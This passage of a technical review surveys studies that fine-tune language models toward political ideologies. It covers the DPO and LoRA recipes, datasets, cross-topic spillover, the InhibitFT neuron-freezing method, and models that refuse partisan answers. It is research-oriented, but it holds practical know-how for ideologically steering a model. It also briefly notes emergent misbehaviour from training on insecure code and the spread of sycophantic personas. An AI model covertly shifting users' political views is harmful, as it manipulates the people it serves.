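In result A, the "No" answer has become 2.5 times as likely and the "Yes" answer half as likely. The bracket in the DPO formula is $\log 2.5 - \log 0.5 = 1.61$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.161) = 0.616$. Result B has the same DPO loss, although the model now gives the preferred answer less often than before. SFT would penalise result B heavily, but the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can fall even when most of the probability goes to answers that nobody chose.

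The loss is still close to its starting value in both cases, because a $\beta$ of 0.1 allows very large changes. To bring $\sigma$ up to 0.9, the odds of "No" against "Yes" would have to rise by a factor of about 3.5 billion. An answer of 200 tokens can reach that factor with small changes to each token's probability, because the changes multiply.

### Training a small part of the model

Most of the studies below don't adjust every weight. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the corrected matrix is

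$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and $s$ is a fixed scale. The number 16 is called the rank. Training $W$ itself would mean adjusting 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. Training $A$ and $B$ means adjusting 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or about 0.8% as many.

The correction can change every entry of $W$, but only in combinations of 16 patterns. Kamal and colleagues found that training so few parameters still changed a model's political leanings, though they had expected it to have no effect.

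The pair $A$ and $B$, called an adapter, can be stored separately from the model, and removing it restores the original model exactly. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) made one adapter for each of several Flemish parties and swapped them on a single copy of Gemma 3 27B, so that it could represent each party in turn.

### Left, right and depolarising models

Rozado's 2024 study was an early demonstration. He used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, each trained for two passes through its own dataset:

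| Model | Main human-written sources | Text snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by authors such as Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by authors such as Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, and a book by Steve McIntosh | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

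Each dataset also included answers that GPT-3.5 itself had written from the intended viewpoint. On the political tests, LeftWingGPT moved left, RightWingGPT moved right and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the centre. Fine-tuning on film reviews or mathematics can also shift a political score, but a general effect of this kind can't explain why LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT moved in opposite directions, since they were trained on similar amounts and kinds of text.

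DepolarizingGPT's result is harder to interpret because, as Rozado points out, a score near the centre can come from moderate answers or from strong left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out. He believes this model gives moderate answers, which is what he designed it to do.

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, showed that someone with a single graphics processor could do something similar with open models. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with rank-16 adapters, using posts from Truth Social as right-wing text and posts from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums as left-wing text. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, discarded posts that had no clear political content or were on the wrong side. For each remaining post, it then wrote an instruction that the post could plausibly answer. This produced 9,000 right-wing and 11,000 left-wing examples for supervised training.

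For DPO, the larger model also wrote 2,800 pairs of opposing answers for the right-wing model and 2,300 for the left-wing one. It was instructed to keep each rejected answer similar to the preferred one in length and points of argument, so that the two would differ mainly in their politics. In one right-wing pair, the preferred answer recommends checking facts with the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one recommends the *New York Times* and the BBC.

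Both kinds of dataset moved the models in the intended direction, on the Political Compass and on a 20-point scale that GPT-4 used to rate the models' opinions of politicians and parties. Training on political text that hadn't been turned into instructions and answers worked less well.

Agiza and colleagues also found that DPO produced more coherent answers than training on the posts. But the text differed as well as the training method, because a large model wrote the DPO answers and social media users wrote the posts. Asked about protectionism, a model trained on posts replied in lower case and repeated itself, as a hurried user might. Supervised training on the model-written answers, without DPO, might have fixed this.

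A model can learn one side's rhetoric without its positions. In one published example, a DPO-trained model whose other answers sound clearly left-wing strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, which the Political Compass treats as an economically right-wing view. It defended this in left-wing terms, saying that lower inflation would help people left behind by stagnant wages. A judge that reads the reasons could therefore rate the answer as left-wing even though the questionnaire would score it as right-wing.

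These studies don't show how much data is enough, because they varied the model, the text and the training method together. Some researchers now use much smaller datasets. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) trains GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 examples at a time, some of them about musical taste, to study whether a political leaning spreads to issues that aren't in the data.

### Training for five positions

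A developer may want a moderately conservative model rather than simply a right-wing one. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tested fine-tuning towards five positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. On energy, for example, the progressive left position is to ban fossil fuels immediately, while the left-wing position is to phase in renewables over a decade.

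The researchers collected statements by 447 American politicians and sorted the politicians into five groups by which bills they had sponsored together in Congress. GPT-4o rewrote the statements as first-person opinions and added matching questions. The number of question-and-answer pairs ranged from 2,093 for the centre to 6,843 for the progressive left. Other training tasks included filling gaps in party manifestos, identifying the subjects of bills and ranking five statements from most to least agreeable.

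The first stage of training produced general left, right and centre versions of each of Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The second refined each left version into two models and each right version into two more, and trained each centre version further. Both stages used rank-16 adapters on a single 16-gigabyte graphics processor.

Fine-tuning made the broad differences between ideologies much larger than prompting did. On the Political Compass, the average gap between the progressive left and the centre was 2.4 points when the researchers only named the ideology in a prompt, and 7.4 points after fine-tuning. On the Political Coordinates test, the gap between the two extremes grew from 4 to 28 points.

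Neighbouring positions were still hard to tell apart. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the conservative-right models scored 1.9 points further right than the right-wing ones, a difference that chance could explain. The two left-wing positions weren't reliably different either. The centre models did differ from both sides, so the five kinds of model formed only three clearly distinct groups on that axis.

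Part of the overlap between neighbouring positions comes from the data. For the ranking task, Paschalides and colleagues favoured sets of five statements in which distant positions contradicted each other and neighbouring ones didn't. In an example from the conference version of the study, *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, the left-wing statement is "I advocate for accessible and affordable healthcare" and the centrist one is "Healthcare should be both affordable and accessible". No model could learn a difference in position from that pair. Sorting politicians by the bills they sponsor has a similar problem, since politicians in neighbouring groups can hold the same view on a given issue.

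The experiment therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning is too imprecise to separate neighbouring political positions. A developer might separate them better by writing training text that states how they differ on each issue. But in existing political text, neighbouring camps often say the same things.

### Adding the ideology to the prompt

Paschalides and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models with the ideology named in the prompt. This added little on the questionnaires and didn't help to separate neighbouring ideological positions. On the Political Coordinates test, it reversed the order of the two right-wing positions, though neither difference was statistically significant.

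Naming the ideology had a different effect on the ranking task. After fine-tuning, the statement rankings of the right-wing and conservative-right versions of Mistral had a correlation of about 0.3. With the ideology in the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.56, while the two extremes disagreed more strongly. The prompt seems to have made the model's political side clearer than its specific position within that side.

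In a third test, the models decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills from Congress. The researchers converted the decisions into a score from 0 for the progressive end to 1 for the conservative end, using the same method as for real politicians:

| Model | Method | Progressive left | Left-wing | Centre | Right-wing | Conservative right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Prompt only | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
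| Phi-2 | Fine-tuning only | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Phi-2 | Both | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | Prompt only | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning only | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | Both | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt only | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning only | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
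| Llama 3 8B | Both | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Here the prompt alone produced a wider range than fine-tuning in all three models, the opposite of the questionnaire result. A likely reason is that each bill came with its sponsor's party. A model told that it is on the conservative right can support Republican bills, whereas a fine-tuned model with no named ideology has to rely on what it learned from the statements. Adding the prompt to fine-tuning widened Mistral's range again but left Llama's almost unchanged. Paschalides and colleagues found no significant overall difference between fine-tuning with and without the prompt, but Mistral's scores suggest that the prompt's effect depends on the model.

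Even when the system message named no ideology, it told the models that they had a "strong and unwavering political ideology" and should never depart from it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding the ideology's name to that message. It doesn't show how the fine-tuned models would answer an ordinary user with an empty system prompt.

### English manifestos and answers in five languages

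Fine-tuning a model in one language can shift its political answers in others. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on English party manifestos from seven countries, including the United States, Britain and South Africa. They tested the models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

To build the training data, the researchers took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing sentences from the manifestos and asked the model whether it agreed with each one. They used every sentence twice, once with each order of the answer options, which made 20,000 examples. For the left-wing model, the preferred answer was to agree with left-wing sentences and disagree with right-wing ones. The right-wing model used the same sentences with the preferences reversed.

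This design avoids two of the false signals that can affect questionnaire scores. Agreement is the preferred answer in exactly half of the examples, so a model can't do well by learning to agree with everything. Reversing the options stops it from learning to pick the first one. The left-wing and right-wing datasets contain the same text, so any difference between the resulting models must come from which answers are preferred.

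The test used 239 statements from European websites that match voters with parties, sorted by issue and asked in many wordings. On most issues, the trained models moved in the intended direction in all five languages. The shift to the right was larger, which Weeber and colleagues attribute to the models' left-leaning starting points. After training, Phi-3.5's answers didn't differ significantly between languages on any issue, and Llama's differed significantly only on the welfare state, and only in the right-wing version. A developer who wanted a model to be conservative in English but not in German would therefore need more than English training data. All five languages are Western European and well represented in training data, so the result may not extend to others.

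The models moved less in a second version of the experiment, where Weeber and colleagues chose sentences using a standard left–right index of manifesto topics instead of their own labels for the eight issues in the test. The researchers suspect that many of the new sentences concerned topics the test didn't cover.

Fine-tuning shifted longer answers less decisively than agree-or-disagree answers. The models wrote short opinionated statements on subjects such as privatisation and policing, which Llama 3.1 70B rated. As intended, the left-trained models wrote the most left-wing statements and the right-trained models the least. But almost all the models, including those trained to the right, still leaned left. Training a model to choose "disagree" evidently doesn't teach it to argue the conservative case equally well.

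Training also produced more unusable answers. The share of answers that clearly agreed or disagreed fell from 99% to 96% in English and from 98% to 87% in French. The before and after figures cover different sets of models, so the comparison is rough. One explanation from Weeber and colleagues is that models trained only in English sometimes answered French questions in English. Another possibility is that DPO moved probability to answers outside the preference pair, as in result B above.

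### From refusing to answering

For some models, the largest effect of political fine-tuning is that they start giving opinions at all. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* made liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The researchers collected free-text responses to 105 statements on subjects such as taxation, abortion and gun control. Another model then sorted each response into one of four levels of agreement or marked it as avoiding the question. The table shows the share that avoided it:

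| Model | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

The study analysed these responses with item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives more weight to questions that distinguish well between test-takers. In its standard form, the probability that a model avoids statement $i$ is

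$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's general tendency to avoid political questions, $b_i$ is the level of that tendency at which it would avoid this statement half the time, and $a_i$ is how sharply the statement separates cautious models from outspoken ones. If $\theta$ is one unit above $b_i$, the probability is 0.88 for a statement with $a_i = 2$ but only 0.62 for one with $a_i = 0.5$. The most informative statement in the study was that the government should put opportunities for economic growth above economic equality.

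A second calculation placed the remaining responses on a scale from left to right. The liberal and conservative versions came out on opposite sides, with the original Llama between them. This separation is partly a product of the scale, which the researchers calibrated on these same models. The figures on avoidance don't have this problem, but they make any measured distance harder to interpret. The original GPT-3.5 took a side in only about 7% of its responses, so its baseline position rests on a small and possibly unusual set of answers, and most of the opinions it stated after fine-tuning were new rather than shifted from earlier ones.

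### Is supervised training enough?

Van Mulders and colleagues argue that supervised training alone does not remove a model's tendency to stay neutral. They wanted Gemma 3 27B to represent Flemish parties in simulated coalition talks based on the 2019 election, where it would have to keep defending its party under pressure. Before fine-tuning, they had the same model turn passages from each party's manifesto into questions a citizen might ask. For each question, it wrote a preferred answer in the party's voice and a rejected one that took an opposing view or avoided taking a position.

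The researchers first used SFT on the preferred answers, which taught the model to say "we will" instead of "the party proposes". They then added DPO on the pairs. In their account, SFT only makes the party's answer more likely, so the model adopts a partisan style but still tends towards encyclopedic neutrality, and a hostile question can bring that neutrality back. DPO directly lowers the probability of the neutral answer.

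The argument is plausible, but the mathematics supports only a weaker version of it. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when SFT makes a partisan answer more likely, it must make others less likely, though it doesn't target specific ones. If the neutral answer was the most common alternative, its probability will probably fall a good deal. Rozado's models and those in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* also shifted substantially without a DPO stage, though neither study tested whether they would hold their positions in an argument.

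Van Mulders and colleagues leave to future work a comparison between their models and versions that had only supervised training, but their early trials suggest that fine-tuning as a whole made a difference. In the simulation, one model acts as the formateur, the politician who leads the talks and drafts the agreement. A model without fine-tuning favoured moderate parties in this role, even though its instructions stated how much power each party had. A model trained on the largest party's manifesto gave that party more weight.

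Fine-tuning didn't make the models reliable sources on their parties' policies. The researchers expected this and let each model look up manifesto passages while it negotiated. Even so, an automated check found that about 22% of the measures in the simulated agreements came from neither a manifesto nor a party's opening position. Many of these were invented budgets, percentages and deadlines. A developer who wants a model to represent a real party has to check the details of its proposals as well as their political direction.

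## Why training on one issue moves others

Fine-tuning a model on one political issue usually moves its answers on other issues too, mostly in the same direction. After researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers about economics, its answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste also moved to the right. Developers can reduce this spillover, but none of the experiments described here changed a model's position on one issue without moving the others.

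Two other effects can look like spillover. A training answer about the economy may mention immigration, so the model is trained on immigration directly. Kamal and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on text with no political content can shift a political score. A good study therefore removes training examples that mention the other issues and includes a control model trained on neutral text.

### A type of speaker, or shared parts

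One explanation for spillover is that a model learns which opinions go together when it is trained to predict text. People who want lower taxes, for example, are more likely to want longer prison sentences, and the same writer often argues for both. When a developer then trains the model on right-wing answers about tax, it can fit them by learning a new position on tax or by writing more like the kind of person who holds that position. Writing like that person also changes its answers on the other issues such a person has views about.

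An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a model answers in a conservative voice 30% of the time and a progressive voice 70% of the time. Answers in the conservative voice favor tax cuts 90% of the time and longer sentences 80% of the time, while answers in the progressive voice favor tax cuts 10% of the time and longer sentences 20% of the time. Overall, the model supports tax cuts 34% of the time and longer sentences 38% of the time. Training on tax alone then raises support for tax cuts to 82%. If the model gets there by using the conservative voice more often, that voice's share must rise to 90%, which raises support for longer sentences to 74%. If the model only learns a new answer on tax, support for longer sentences stays at 38%. A change in the mix of voices would have almost no effect on answers to a question where the two voices barely differ.

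The other explanation is that different issues share parts of the model's internal structure. When training changes a weight to shift the model's answers on tax, it also changes whatever else that weight affects. This explanation doesn't require an imagined speaker, because two issues could share internal units just because both are usually about whether the government should do more.

Both explanations can be true, because a model that represents types of speaker must do so somewhere in its weights. But they suggest different remedies. If the model infers a speaker, the training data should avoid evoking a familiar type. If particular units represent general political stance, a developer could protect them during training. Similar effects occur outside politics. Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave more widely, and *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) tests how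 far unsafe and sycophantic personas spread after fine-tuning.

### One topic out of six

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, made IdeoINST, a dataset for testing spillover. It contains about 6,000 questions and requests on six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 generated them from a smaller set of Pew Research Center survey questions, then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each.

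The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on up to about 1,000 answers from a single topic, after removing questions that a language model judged relevant to any of the other five topics. GPT-4 then labelled the trained models' answers as left, neutral or right. A model's score on a topic, from −1 to 1, was its share of right-leaning answers minus its share of left-leaning ones.

Training on one topic moved most of the others in the same direction. Some of GPT-3.5's scores on the economy rose by nearly 2 points after right-wing training, meaning almost all its answers changed from left to right. Right-wing training on race also made its answers on science strongly right-wing. Training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender was enough to bring Llama 2's scores on race and the economy close to −1. The same number of right-leaning answers about gender barely changed its immigration score.

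GPT-4 wrote the training answers and also judged the results, so it might have been recognising its own partisan phrases. To address this, Chen and colleagues also gave the trained models the Political Compass Test. Whatever the training topic, left-wing training moved the models towards the libertarian left and right-wing training moved them towards the authoritarian right, so the direction of the spillover doesn't depend on using GPT-4 as the judge.

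The size of the effect is less certain, because the main test prompted the models to give a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology". A model that would normally present both sides had to take one, and training on a single topic may have mainly changed which side it took. Users rarely ask for this, so they might see a smaller shift.

### Two hundred answers about economics

The test with GPT-4.1 comes from *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, published in July 2026. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. They then asked each copy about ten other topics, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each question, the shift is

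$$\text{shift} = \bar{s}_{\text{after}} - \bar{s}_{\text{before}}$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{after}}$ is the fine-tuned copy's average score over repeated answers and $\bar{s}_{\text{before}}$ is that of the original GPT-4.1. If the average score on a question about prison sentences falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the shift is −0.30. The researchers averaged the shifts within each topic and counted a topic as affected if its average was reliably different from zero.

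Answers on all ten topics moved in the expected direction, by an average of −0.20 for the right-trained copy and +0.19 for the left-trained one. Answers to control questions about hobbies and games barely moved. In a version without a judge, the models had to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing option. The right-trained copy chose the left-wing option 23% of the time and the left-trained copy 84% of the time.

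Another comparison tested whether the same examples would have this effect in a prompt. The researchers put five of the training questions and answers in GPT-4.1's system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. They repeated this with five random selections of examples. The table shows some of the average shifts:

| Topic | Right-leaning: fine-tuned | Right-leaning: five examples | Left-leaning: fine-tuned | Left-leaning: five examples |
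|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (new questions) | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Cultural taste | −0.14 | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

The researchers conclude that a few examples in a prompt can preview the effects of fine-tuning with little compute, producing smaller shifts in the same direction. The left-leaning examples fit this conclusion well, producing about 70% of the fine-tuned model's average shift across the ten topics. The right-leaning examples produced only about 5%, and they moved criminal justice slightly to the left. A developer relying on this preview would have missed most of the spillover from right-leaning training.

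Spillover also depended on tone. The original answers were in dry, academic prose. When the researchers rewrote them in a chat assistant's usual tone without changing the content, the average shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.13 for the right-leaning answers and from +0.19 to +0.16 for the left-leaning ones. This fits the idea that the model infers a speaker from the answers it is trained on, since an opinion in the assistant's normal voice is weaker evidence of a different speaker.

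### Balanced answers and extreme ones

Even training on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right on the other topics, by an average of 0.05. The researchers take this as a sign that balanced economics still has right-wing associations relative to the model's starting point. The shift mostly made a left-leaning model less left-leaning. On new economics questions, the trained copy scored 0.50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 0.54 for the original, and it chose the left-wing option in 60% of the forced choices.

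The balanced copy also serves as a control, because its training used the same questions and style. If the balanced data accounts for a shift of −0.05, the right-wing slant accounts for about −0.15 and the left-wing slant for about +0.25. This control matters even more in the repeat of the experiment on Gemma 3 12B. Right-leaning answers moved that model by −0.04 and balanced ones by −0.06, so the judge's scores show no effect of the right-wing slant. The forced choices do show an effect, since Gemma chose the left-wing option 21% of the time after right-leaning training and 32% after balanced training.

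The researchers also tested for extreme views, using 85 prompts on hard-right themes and 85 on hard-left themes. A judge scored each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme). Because many of these prompts invited an extreme reply, the researchers also asked eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", and counted how often the reply was extreme.

| Economics answers used in training | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts | Extreme replies to open questions |
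|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Right-leaning, assistant's tone | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |

Training on right-wing answers and training on balanced answers both raised the score on the hard-right prompts from 0.09 to 0.28, so the rise is not clear evidence of an effect specific to right-wing training. The right-trained copy also became more extreme on the hard-left prompts. A likely reason is that training on academic discussion made the model more willing to adopt whatever premise a prompt contained. The two copies did differ in a later run with more answers to each hard-right prompt, where the original model scored 0.14 on the same scale, the balanced copy 0.29 and the right-trained copy 0.40.

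The open questions give better evidence because nothing in them invites an extreme answer. Only the copy trained on right-leaning answers in academic prose often gave extreme answers, at a rate of 28%. That estimate is imprecise because there were only eight questions, and the researchers' interval runs from 7% to 48%. But the rate fell to 2% when the training answers were in the assistant's tone, which again suggests that the style of the training answers affects how far their politics spread.

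The training did not make the model noticeably worse at school mathematics. The economics-trained copies all scored within one percentage point of the original model's 94.6% on a standard set of word problems.

### Music, guns and the package of opinions

If a model infers a type of speaker from its training data, training on non-political data should also shift its political answers. The same study tested this with two sets of answers to 100 questions about music, one expressing the tastes of a conservative country fan and the other those of a progressive listener who prefers pop, indie and hip-hop. Training on the country fan's answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right by an average of about 0.22 on the ten topics, slightly more than training on the economics answers did.

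A third set of music answers, in the voice of a snobbish lover of classical music, moved the model to the right on personal relationships and to the left on the environment. This pattern could plausibly result from imitating a certain kind of professor, but not from simply becoming more right-wing.

The researchers also used Pew Research Center survey questions to measure how much closer each model's answers were to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The left- and right-trained economics copies differed by 0.14 on economic inequality, which was close to their training topic, but by 0.24 on a 2020 survey about guns and only 0.01 on trust in science. Spillover therefore doesn't simply fade as topics become less similar to the training data. It may follow the divide between the parties, although this measure can also move further on questions where the parties are further apart.

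### Political neurons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the shared units directly. They studied neurons, the individual units of the multilayer perceptrons, in four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the six IdeoINST topics, they trained a left-wing and a right-wing copy of the model. They ran both copies on the same text and compared the activations of every neuron:

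$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}(j) - a_i^{\text{left}}(j)\right)^2}$$

Here $a_i^{\text{right}}(j)$ and $a_i^{\text{left}}(j)$ are the activations of neuron $i$ at token $j$ in the right-wing and left-wing copies, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A neuron with a high score activates very differently in the two copies.

The researchers selected roughly the highest-scoring 5% of neurons for each topic. They called a selected neuron general if it was on the lists for all six topics, and topic-specific otherwise. General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so the six lists were nearly the same.

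So much overlap would be surprising if the model stored each issue in a separate place, but it doesn't prove that these neurons are political. Most are in the last layers, and some may change a lot after any fine-tuning. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on different kinds of film review would help rule this out.

A patching test gives better evidence. The researchers recorded the selected neurons' activations in a copy of the model trained to lean right, then inserted them into the same neurons of the original model as it generated text. Inserting the general neurons' activations moved the text to the right on all topics, while inserting the topic-specific neurons' activations moved it mainly on the matching topic. The pattern was similar in all four models, so these neurons do affect the text's political leaning, though they may also have other functions.

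### Freezing the shared neurons

If general neurons carry the spillover, preventing them from learning should confine the change to one topic. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method they call InhibitFT. It fine-tunes the model on right-leaning answers about one topic but freezes the weights of the general neurons. The researchers measured spillover as the typical change on the other five topics:

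$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{t}\left(S_t^{\text{trained}} - S_t^{\text{original}}\right)^2}$$

where $S_t$ is the model's score on topic $t$, from −1 for entirely left-wing answers to 1 for entirely right-wing ones. The table averages their results over the six possible training topics:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Share of spillover removed by freezing general neurons |
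|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 35% |

Zhang and colleagues report that freezing selected neurons reduced spillover by about 20% on average. For three of the models, that figure matches the drop in points on the scale, such as from 0.52 to 0.32. As a share of the original spillover, the reduction is 33–40%, so about 60% or more remained. The trained topic still moved about as far as before. Freezing random neurons had no such benefit, so the choice of neurons mattered.

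One possible reason is that a neuron had to be important for all six topics to count as general. A neuron that was important for only five stayed trainable and could still carry a change from one topic to another. The method also left the attention components and about 95% of the perceptron neurons trainable, and training can use any of them to produce the same answers.

A neuron's activations can change even when its weights are frozen. Most general neurons are in the last layers, and their activations depend on what earlier layers pass to them. If training changes those earlier layers, a frozen neuron can still respond as if the model had become more right-wing.

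Freezing more neurons prevented less spillover. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to give right-wing answers about crime, spillover was 0.85 with no freezing, 0.43 with a 5% threshold and 0.70 with a 25% threshold. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the wider threshold separates general from topic-specific neurons less accurately. But the wider threshold should freeze all the neurons that the narrower one does, plus others, so it is odd that most of the benefit disappeared. Perhaps training then makes larger changes to the weights that are still free, and those changes affect other topics.

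Some of the remaining 60% may not be spillover. The formula counts any change in a score, including random variation. If each topic has 100 test questions, chance alone could change a score near zero by around 0.1. The judge also had to label every answer as either left or right, so a small change in wording can reverse the label.

### A prediction that failed

The music results suggest that a model can infer someone's politics from their tastes. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested a similar idea and found no such pattern. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name sports teams from coastal American states as its favourites, and another to name teams from the South. He predicted that the coastal copy would become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative, and registered nine test questions in advance. Each asked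 for a rating from 0 to 9, for example of support for gay marriage or for the Republican Party.

Both copies changed in much the same way. Each gave more support than the original to the right to bear arms, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one. Both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, where the original had given 5. Because the coastal copy's support for gun rights also rose, the southern copy's increase was not spillover from southern culture, as it might have seemed if the study had trained only that copy.

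Terry offers two other explanations. The original model tends to deny having opinions, and both datasets trained it to state a preference without hedging, so the copies may have learned to give opinions in general. They may also have become less coherent. When he asked the southern copy why it had rated its support for gay marriage at 1, it said in one reply that it should have answered 9.

A likely reason music produced a partisan shift and sport didn't is the content of the answers. The music answers often gave reasons and had a recognisable attitude, while the sports answers were just team names. Coastal and southern are also poor proxies for liberal and conservative, since several southern states are on the coast. The number of examples can't explain the difference, as both studies used about 100, but they used different models, so the comparison is inconclusive.

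### An issue area left out of training

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues tested in September 2026 whether a partisan shift extends to an area of politics left out of the training. They used DPO to train pairs of models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. They based the feedback on real survey results showing how many people in each party chose each answer.

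The researchers measured the partisan gap by giving each answer a margin. The margin is the share of Democrats who chose the answer minus the share of Republicans who did, so an answer chosen by 60% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans has a margin of 0.4. The gap between two models is the average difference between the margins of their answers.

The researchers then removed one of four areas from the training data and tested the models only on that area. The areas were foreign policy; government, democracy and media; economics and welfare; and culture, identity and immigration. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept about two thirds of its original partisan gap with one prompt format and more than four fifths with another. Mistral 7B showed a stable partisan gap mainly on economics and welfare. GPT-OSS-20B's paired models often gave different answers, but the differences didn't consistently match the parties.

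These results show that training on many issues can shift a model's answers on another, which is easier than shifting its answers on many issues by training on one. Each model learned from 500 questions across all the other areas, which gave it far more information about its audience's politics than a single issue would. The test sets were also small, with eight questions on foreign policy. Still, the same feedback had different effects in different models, so a developer can't assume that spillover measured in one model will be the same in another.

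Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on one survey topic at a time to match the distribution of the American public's answers. Training on one topic improved the match on nearly all the others. Some of this probably came from learning that survey answers are spread over several options, because making the model less certain also brought it closer to the public. But the improvement was largest between certain related topics, such as when the model was trained on politics and tested on trust in institutions. That supports the idea that models have learned which opinions go together, although the study didn't measure whether the model moved left or right.

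### How far one issue can move alone

Fine-tuning a model on a single issue doesn't yet reliably change that issue alone. In small open models, freezing the general neurons removes a third to two fifths of the spillover to other issues, but it requires access to the weights and twelve extra rounds of training to find those neurons.

Adding ordinary text to the training data is easier. When the researchers mixed the 200 economics answers with 200 general answers on subjects such as programming, the average spillover in GPT-4.1 fell from about −0.20 to −0.02 for right-leaning training, and from about +0.20 to +0.10 for left-leaning training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* doesn't report whether the model's views on economics still shifted, so the extra text may also have weakened the intended change. Dilution isn't always enough. Chen and colleagues found substantial spillover in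 Llama 2 even when political answers made up only 2% of the training data.

Another option is to train the model on the new answers for one issue together with its original answers on the others. This would directly train it to keep its other positions, and the combined answers wouldn't closely match a familiar type of speaker. These studies didn't test this approach.

Some spillover is also reasonable. A model that learns to oppose a minimum wage because the state shouldn't set prices ought to become more sceptical of rent control, and preventing that change would make it less consistent. That principle gives it no reason to change its views on prison sentences or same-sex marriage, so questions about such issues are a better test of whether the training has changed more than it should.

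## Why some models do not move: refusal, missing knowledge or trained neutrality

Some models barely respond to attempts to shift their politics, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is the best-studied example. It often refuses when told to answer as a conservative. When Tam amplified individual partisan features inside the model, it kept writing balanced text. Gemma 2 9B, an instruct model of about the same size, adopts conservative views much more readily.

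There are three competing explanations. Training may have given Llama a rule against answering. Llama may lack the internal features it needs to answer from a conservative point of view. Or it may have those features, but instruction training has stopped them from affecting its text. The difference matters to developers because a little fine-tuning can remove a habit of refusing, but a model that lacks knowledge must first learn it. So far, the evidence counts against missing knowledge, at least for Llama, but doesn't clearly distinguish between the other two explanations.

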